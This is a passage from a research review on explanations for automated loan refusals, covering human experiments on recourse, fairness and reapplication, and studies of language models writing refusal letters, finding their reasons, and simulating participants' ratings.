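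The researchers measured trust by whether participants chose the AI, which they call "demonstrated trust", because critics consider self-reported trust unreliable. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so relying on it was often sensible, but the study did not test whether intervals would also increase reliance on a bad model. Loan applicants do not get to choose whether to rely on the AI, and they need to know what to change before they apply again.

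### Choosing what to change

Upadhyay and colleagues tested this more directly, in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants played career counsellors who helped students reapply for internships. They saw a student's ratings in four skills, from zero to five stars, and a letter explaining why the student had been rejected. They then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course would add one star to a skill. The student needed to win the internship as soon as possible. Participants earned 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing if the plan failed.

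In the first experiment, the letter contained either a counterfactual, which gave one set of ratings that would have won the internship, or a list of reasons, which ranked the three most important skills. The list resembles the principal reasons that American lenders give. Some students had a timetable that let them follow the counterfactual in two semesters. Others had a timetable that made following it take three, although a plan with different courses would have taken only two. The second experiment compared the list with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the third compared the list with two counterfactuals.

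| Alternative to the list | Successful plans (alternative / list) | Semesters needed when the timetable conflicted (alternative / list) | Share who preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

About three quarters of participants preferred the alternative each time, although it led to slower plans whenever the timetable conflicted. Neither one counterfactual nor the bar chart significantly increased the number of successful plans. A counterfactual gives one option that works, and most people followed it closely, even if that meant waiting for the third semester. The list ranked the skills, which gave people some idea of what they could substitute. When the courses for the most important skill came too late, many chose the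 next skill instead.

People made more successful plans with two counterfactuals than with the list, so their preference for two counterfactuals was partly justified. The averages in the table cover only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters. An average of 2.95 therefore means that about 5% of the successful plans took two semesters, and 2.36 means that about 64% did. If the overall success rates also held for the conflicting timetables, two counterfactuals would produce about 88 successful plans per 100 students, of which 4 would take two semesters. The list would produce 72, of which 46 would take two semesters. A student facing eviction might prefer the list, while one who could wait would do better with two counterfactuals. When one of the two counterfactuals suited the timetable, people usually spotted it, and their plans were faster than with the list.

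Participants also had little chance to discover which format served them better. Upadhyay and colleagues told them how many of their plans had succeeded in total, but not with each format. The question about preference then showed both formats without the timetable that had put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. People who preferred counterfactuals praised their exact numbers, which are reasonable to want when nothing conflicts with them. However, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* found counterfactuals unpopular.

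The list may work less well for loans. In these experiments, every extra star helped, every course cost the same, and each skill had a fixed weight, so a ranking was a fairly safe guide. A loan applicant might learn that the biggest factor against her was her short credit history, which she can do little about. With a model like VanNostrand's, which sometimes favoured lower incomes, a ranking might even lead her to change something in the wrong direction. The participants were also planning courses for somebody else to take.

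### Deciding whether to apply again

Gemalmaz and Yin's loan games come closer to measuring what applicants do, because players spent money on their own applications. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) used a simpler version of the game described earlier. Players could keep applying or quit, but they could not improve their credit scores. Each application again cost 50 coins, and each approval paid 100.

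The researchers randomly assigned the 809 players in the first experiment to a red or a blue group. Some faced a fair model and others a model that favoured the red group. The table gives each player's chance of approval and the average number of coins gained or lost per application.

| Credit score | Fair model | Biased model, red group | Biased model, blue group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 or higher | 70% (+20) | 90% (+40) | 50% (0) |
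| Below 660 | 30% (−20) | 40% (−10) | 20% (−30) |

After each round, a chart showed how often the lender had approved other applicants in each group, so players could roughly estimate their own chances. Compared with players who faced the fair model, those in the disfavoured blue group rated the lender 0.68 points lower for fairness, on a scale from 6 to 30, and applied 0.69 fewer times. Lower ratings therefore went with fewer applications, but the bias had also reduced these players' chances of approval. They might have stopped applying because the lender seemed unfair or because applying was no longer worthwhile.

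A second experiment, with 636 new players, separated the two explanations. Everyone was in the red group and had the same chance of approval as under the fair model. Only the lender's treatment of the blue group varied. Players applied about equally often whether the blue group did better, worse or the same, but their fairness ratings were highest when the lender favoured the blue group. Some players commented that the lender approved many people overall and took this as a sign of fairness, which may explain the ratings.

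When Gemalmaz and Yin combined the two experiments, they found that fairness ratings and applications depended on different things. An increase of 10 percentage points in the lender's overall approval rate was associated with about one more point of perceived fairness, but it had no detectable effect on how often people applied. Applications depended weakly on the player's own chance of approval. A rise in that chance from 30% to 70%, which turns an average loss of 20 coins into a gain of 20, was associated with only about 1.5 more applications. Many players must have quit while applying was still profitable on average, or continued after it had become unprofitable.

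The first experiment also shows that people's stated principles can be poor predictors of their behaviour. After the game, players rated their agreement with statements such as "I would only use an AI system if it is fair to everyone". Those who agreed more strongly applied less often under both models, and Gemalmaz and Yin found no sign that bias in the model deterred them more than it deterred other players. People who say they would leave an unfair lender may simply be warier of all automated lenders.

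### Paying to improve

In the 2024 follow-up described earlier, players could also pay to try to raise their credit scores. Gemalmaz and Yin ran three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 people. Bias raised or lowered a player's chance of approval by 10 percentage points. A player with a score between 600 and 650 had a 57% chance of approval under the fair model and gained an average of 7 coins per application. A player with the same score in the disfavoured group had a 47% chance and lost an average of 3 coins per application.

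Moving up one level added 7 percentage points regardless of group, so bias did not change the benefit of a better score per application. Players in the disfavoured group did not try detectably harder or less hard. In the first experiment, players made 4.11 attempts on average under both models, and applied 6.23 times under the fair model and 6.58 times under the biased one. Yet those in the disfavoured group rated the lender 1.41 points less fair on the same scale from 6 to 30.

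In the second experiment, the chance that an attempt to improve would succeed depended on the player's current score. For half of the players, it fell from 80% at the bottom to 8% near the top, so those who most needed to improve could do so easily. Bias had no reliable effect on these players' fairness ratings. For the other half, the chance rose from 8% to 80%, and the disfavoured group rated the lender 2.14 points less fair. A realistic way to improve may soften people's judgment of a biased lender. That would make recourse attractive to a lender that wants to keep its customers without removing the bias, and Gemalmaz and Yin warn against using it as a substitute for fixing the model.

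The third experiment replaced the red and blue groups with participants' own gender. Women who faced a model biased against women rated it 1.38 points less fair, but they did not reliably change how often they applied or tried to improve. Gemalmaz and Yin told players that their bonus depended on their coins, but paid everyone the same so that women would not lose money.

The researchers suggest that the chance to improve made players think more about money and less about fairness, which would explain why bias reduced applications in the 2022 game but not in this one. The evidence for a real difference between the games is weak. In the first follow-up experiment, the estimated effect of being in the disfavoured group ranged from 0.88 fewer applications to 1.01 more, which includes the drop of 0.69 in the 2022 game. The average effect across all the follow-up experiments is close to zero,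 but the gap between that average and the 2022 result could be due to chance.

The games show that repeat applications are not evidence that applicants consider the lender fair, although the games did not test explanations. They had only one lender, so a player who left had nowhere else to apply. A real applicant who feels mistreated can try another bank, so her opinion of the first bank may matter more.

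### When people avoid an explanation

Unlike applicants, loan officers can have a reason to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with the help of an AI's predictions. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

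*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Compared with people on a fixed bonus, those whose bonus depended on repayment were keener to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, by about 10 percentage points in one version of the experiment. The difference faded when the explanations were purely financial or when the researchers hid the borrowers' demographic details. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers were more likely to overrule it, which could cost them their bonus. An applicant whom the model penalises has the opposite interest, because the same explanation could help her challenge the decision.

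A second experiment may be more relevant to applicants. Participants considered a loan that the AI had marked as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. The researchers then told them that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because anyone who learned that the gap had caused the rating would now know not to trust the rating. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

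Refused applicants often have this kind of private knowledge. A woman who spent two years studying may see little use in a notice that gives a gap in her employment as the reason for refusal, since she knows the gap was harmless. But she can learn from the notice which certificate to send the lender. If applicants make the same mistake as Chan's participants, they will underrate the explanations that would help them most. Chan's participants were not judging refusals of their own, so researchers would need to test this on applicants.

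### What a study of real applicants would need

None of these experiments followed rejected loan applicants, and the Australian survey of rejected job seekers did not track what they did next. These studies therefore cannot show how many applicants who say they will follow a plan actually do so.

A lender could test whether ratings predict understanding and behaviour by adding a survey to a year-long trial like the one suggested earlier for comparing plans. It would randomly divide refused applicants into three groups. One would get the legally required notice, another the same notice with a single plan, and the third the same notice with a range for each feature. A week later, the lender would ask a random half of each group how fair the notice seemed and whether they intended to act on it. It would also show them a few sample applications and ask which ones they thought the lender would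 approve. The other half would get no questions, because asking people about their intentions may prompt them to act.

Over the following year, the lender would record who reduced their debts, reapplied, got the loan or complained. With applicants' consent, credit records could show who had borrowed elsewhere. Without those records, someone who followed the advice and borrowed from another bank would look like someone who gave up. The lender's own records would also cover applicants who didn't answer the survey, and these may be the angriest or busiest people.

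If 10% of one group and 13% of another eventually got a loan, the lender would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. With that many, the lender could compare the notices and use the survey answers to check whether people who gave higher ratings were more likely to act. But three notices are too few to establish whether the best-rated notice is generally the most effective. Testing that would require several lenders to run the experiment with different notices.

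A strong link between intentions and actions would not by itself show that the notice changed what applicants did. An applicant who already expects a raise may say she will follow a plan to earn more, then get the raise and the loan even though the notice made no difference. The lender could reduce this problem by asking everyone, on the original application form, what changes they expect in their income and debts over the next year.

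## Can language models write the explanations or stand in for participants?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn an applicant's record and a decision into a readable letter within seconds. They can also fill in researchers' questionnaires in place of participants, at a fraction of the cost. A lender could use one model to write its rejection letters and another to predict how applicants would react, without consulting any applicants. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly in separate studies and often outside lending.

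### Rewording the reasons or guessing them

The statistical model that scores an applicant is usually separate from the language model that writes her letter, so the language model has no access to the reasons for a refusal unless the lender supplies them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained two credit-risk models on about 39,000 LendingClub loans, with 24 features per borrower, and computed which features most influenced each prediction. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the features for 500 borrowers.

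When the prompt contained the correct ranking of features, the language models copied it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 lists was in a feature's name, where "Past 2 Years" became "Past 2 Months". When the prompt contained only the borrower's details, the predicted risk and the outcome, on average between 6% and 23% of the four features the language models listed were among the four that mattered most. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give 17%, and three of the six pairings of a language model with a credit model did worse than that. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the figures to between 18% and 52%.

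Newer language models may guess better, but they cannot read weights that the lender has not given them. American lenders must state the true principal reasons for a refusal, so they need to compute the reasons first and use the language model only for the wording. Geng and colleagues conclude the same. But their models produced ranked lists, so the study does not show whether a model would add something false when turning the list into a letter.

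### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

A letter can give a correct reason and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, was given the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home.

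Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. In the notation used earlier, where x₀ is the applicant's profile and h is the decision rule, an explanation has recourse validity if

h(x) = approve for at least one profile x that differs from x₀ only in the facts the explanation cites

A change counts as recourse only if the person is still asking for the same thing. A student who wants one kind of grant does not gain recourse by applying for another. Advice to borrow less is therefore a borderline case, because it counts as recourse only if the loan amount is not part of the applicant's request.

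Whether a single reason is enough depends on how the decision rule combines the facts. The invented lender adds up points, so an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 2,000 can get approved by changing either one. A letter that mentions only her debt therefore has recourse validity. Now suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a debt in collection, and she has one. She then has two independent reasons for refusal, the collection account and the combination of her income and debt. A letter that covers only one of these reasons lacks recourse validity. It must cite at least one fact from each, such as the collection account and her income.

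Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Three covered American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four controlled access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when two or more reasons applied, citing just one of them almost never gave recourse. The models read the rules, the request and the decision, then wrote a short explanation for the official record. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of their explanations. The 11 smallest models ranged from 23% to 70%. The rate fell as the number of independent reasons grew:

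| Independent reasons | Smallest models | Four open models with extended reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Arunkumar asked three language models to judge a sample of the explanations, and they gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Those ratings barely separated explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. In random pairs with one of each kind, the best judge rated the one that gave recourse higher about 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the same judge's figure rose to 97%. The weakest judge reached only 67%, so a lender would have to test a judge before relying on it. A lender that has its own decision rule doesn't need a judge, because it can change the cited facts and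 rerun the application.

Instructing a model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference, but the same three averaged 95% when the prompt listed every reason, computed from the rules. As in the credit-risk study, the models were far better at wording reasons than at finding them.

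Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the letter recommends a different one. Arunkumar therefore had 13 models write directly to the applicant and applied the changes they proposed. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of explanations had recourse validity, but only 8% to 56% contained advice that worked as written. Some refusals depended on facts such as citizenship, so no advice could have reversed them. The study did not measure whether the models told applicants this.

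These percentages do not measure how often real applicants receive useless advice. Arunkumar generated the cases from possible combinations of facts without considering how common each is, and none of the rules came from a commercial lender. Lenders that score applicants by adding up points should have the problem less often than lenders with many separate grounds for refusal. A notice limited to four reasons, the usual maximum in American lending, can still leave out a fifth that would block the next application.

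Arunkumar wrote 120 refusals for a study of human readers, then tested them on six language models, with no human participants. The models chose which facts they would change. Their choices dealt with every reason for the refusal in 1% to 4% of trials when the explanation gave one reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when it gave them all. All six did better with the full list, but the size of the improvement varied so much between models that the results give little idea of how much the full list would help a person.

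### What people think of model-written letters

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict lenders' decisions from American mortgage records and to explain those decisions in plain, polite language. For each of several real applications, 110 online workers read a summary and chose whether they would rather receive a message from the trained model or one from the original model.

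Participants chose the trained model's message in 418 of 536 comparisons (78%) and rated it higher on all seven 1-to-5 scales. Perceived reasonableness rose from 3.76 to 4.22, fairness from 4.18 to 4.55, actionability from 3.44 to 4.05 and satisfaction from 3.69 to 4.45.

The two messages could also announce different decisions. Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the trained model approved about 87% of the test applications and the original model only about 58%. If the rated applications were typical, at least 29% of the pairs matched an approval from the trained model with a refusal from the original. People prefer approvals, and in the Mechanical Turk experiment they rated a decision as fairer when it favoured them. The politeness ratings also suggest that something besides the wording influenced participants. Polite phrases were equally frequent in the two models' test messages,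 yet participants rated the trained model's messages 0.46 points more polite.

Cheng and colleagues report the ratings of approvals and refusals together, so their results do not show how people react to a model-written refusal. The experiment also had no conventional notice for comparison. A better test would refuse everyone for the same computed reasons, then give half of them a standard list of those reasons and the other half a letter in which a language model had reworded the list. Any difference in the ratings would come from the wording.

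Studies outside this setting suggest that people like explanations in ordinary prose. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) reports a pilot in which 12 of 20 participants preferred model-written narratives to bar graphs, four preferred the graphs and four had no preference. This is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur by chance about 8% of the time if people liked both formats equally. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports stronger results from a fake-review detection task. Participants rated model-written explanations better than highlighted words on all six measures, with the largest effects for understandability and satisfaction.

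Neither study tested whether acting on the explanations would work. The housing explanation was clear and accurate and cited the correct regulation, so the family would have had good reason to rate it highly before applying again. People can also trust empty or incomplete explanations, so a lender should check the content of model-written letters before asking anyone to rate them.

### Predicting people's ratings

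Researchers who want language models to replace participants first need human ratings to compare the models' ratings with. Domnich, Välja and colleagues collected a dataset for this purpose in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (AAAI 2025). They asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight measures, including feasibility, fairness, trust and overall satisfaction. Many of the explanations came from existing algorithms, and the researchers deliberately made some bad, for example by recommending a change of age. After removing ten careless respondents, they averaged the ratings for each explanation and sorted the averages into low, medium and high.

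Without training on these ratings, the best model, GPT-4, chose the right category 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. After training on 80% of the average ratings, two versions of Llama 3 reached 85% on the rest. But in that test, the models had already seen how people rated the same explanations on other measures. People who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on nearly everything, so those ratings revealed part of the answer. On six explanations the models had never seen, the best result was 81%.

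Results were weaker than the average on the measures that matter most for recourse. "Trust" in this study meant the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. On new explanations, the best trained model predicted trust correctly only half the time and feasibility 67% of the time. These figures are very imprecise because there were only six explanations per measure. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

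Domnich and colleagues also trained separate models to imitate four individual participants. Accuracy was 87% to 90% for three participants but only 66% for the fourth. Such a model could help a lender predict what a particular applicant will find feasible, but the lender would first have to collect many ratings from her, and it would be simpler to ask her which changes she can make.

### Repeating the car-loan experiment with models

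*Beyond Proxy Metrics* used 14 language models to repeat five earlier studies of people, including the car-loan experiment by Tominaga and colleagues. In the original, people's willingness to act fell as plans got larger and then levelled off, but size had no detectable average effect on perceived reasonableness. The original materials were unavailable, so the new version differed in several ways:

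| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Whose details? | Their own | Those of 39 applicants in old German credit records |
| What would change? | Job title, education, working hours, home ownership and so on | Loan amount and length, existing loans, savings and checking account |
| Would the plan reverse the refusal? | No | Yes |
| How was each numerical change scaled? | By the feature's range | By the feature's standard deviation |
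| Which ratings were analysed against size? | Reasonableness and willingness to act | Willingness to act |

The researchers generated 200 plans and asked 14 models to imagine being the applicant. All the models were less willing to carry out larger plans. The rank correlation between smaller plan size and greater willingness averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.15 for o4-mini to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

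These correlations are between each model's ratings and the size of the plans, not between the models' ratings and people's, because no person had rated the same plans. A correlation of 0.76 means that a model responded quite consistently to size, perhaps more consistently than people would, so the model with the highest correlation is not necessarily the most humanlike.

The correlations also cannot show whether willingness levels off. If five plans, from smallest to largest, receive ratings of 6, 3, 2, 2 and 2, willingness falls and then plateaus, and the rank correlation is 0.89. Ratings of 6, 4, 5, 3 and 2 fall fairly steadily, but their rank correlation is almost the same, at 0.90. Telling the two patterns apart requires looking at the shape of the curve. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* plots a fitted curve for each model but reports no test of whether it flattens. Even if some curves do, the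 change of dataset would make it hard to tell whether the models had reproduced the human plateau or reacted to different plans.

The finding about reasonableness is also untested. The models rated how reasonable each plan was as an explanation, but the researchers analysed only willingness. They decided after the fact to leave the number of changed features out of the main results, because that measure treats cutting a loan by one mark the same as cutting it by 1,000. They have released the raw data, so others could check whether the models' reasonableness ratings depend on distance. False reasons might explain the result of the original experiment, but they could not explain this one, because every plan would have reversed the refusal.

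The models' written reasoning offers some indirect evidence. The researchers grouped 13 comments from the original participants into eight themes, then used another language model to look for those themes in 420 responses. Responses that called a change easy reliably showed greater willingness in 10 of the 14 models, and those that called it too much effort reliably showed less in 11. The themes about reasonableness were less consistent. Complaints that a change was too small to justify a refusal, like the graduate's "That's it?", reliably went with lower reasonableness ratings in only four models, and the view that a large gap justified the refusal reliably went with higher ratings in only two. The models therefore seem better at imitating people's thoughts about effort than about whether a refusal makes sense.

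### What agreement in ranking can support

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* aims to rank explanations in the same order people do, not to reproduce their exact ratings. A model with inaccurate ratings can still order two explanations correctly, as long as its two errors differ by less than the gap between the human ratings. Suppose people give one letter 3.3 and another 2.9. A model that rates both a full point too high gives them 4.3 and 3.9, so the order is still correct. If it rates the first 1.0 too high and the second 1.5 too high, it gives them 4.3 and 4.4, which reverses the order.

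Simulation is therefore most reliable when differences between explanations are large, which is also when it is least needed. In Langer and Valera's experiment, naming a factor raised procedural fairness by 0.66 points over giving no reason, and advice added only another 0.10. A model could easily get the first comparison right, but it could reverse the second if its errors for the two explanations differed slightly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* found the same pattern in its other four tasks. Across 26 comparisons, more models matched the human order when the human averages were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

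A model's ranking can also match people's by luck. Three of those four tasks compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions is exactly right one time in six, and half of all possible orderings have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. Collecting more responses from the same model gives a more precise estimate of the model's ranking, but that ranking may still differ from people's.

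A correct ranking of averages also doesn't show how much people disagree. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 language models with 216 people who rated explanations of recommendations. Some models' rankings agreed moderately with people's, but people disagreed with one another significantly more than the models did. People also disagree about recourse. Users of the GAM Coach tool differed sharply on how easily they could change the loan amount, so a plan based on simulated averages could be one that many applicants would refuse.

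Even if language models simulated applicants' ratings perfectly, a lender could not rely on those ratings to predict how many applicants will pay off a debt and reapply, since real applicants' ratings may not predict that either. A lender could reasonably use the models to narrow down a long list of drafts. With ten versions of a notice, it could run each recommended change through its own decision rule, discard the versions whose advice would not change the decision, and have several language models rank the rest. It could then test the top two or three on people, along with one low-ranked version. If people preferred the low-ranked version, the lender would know not to rely on the models' ranking of the others.
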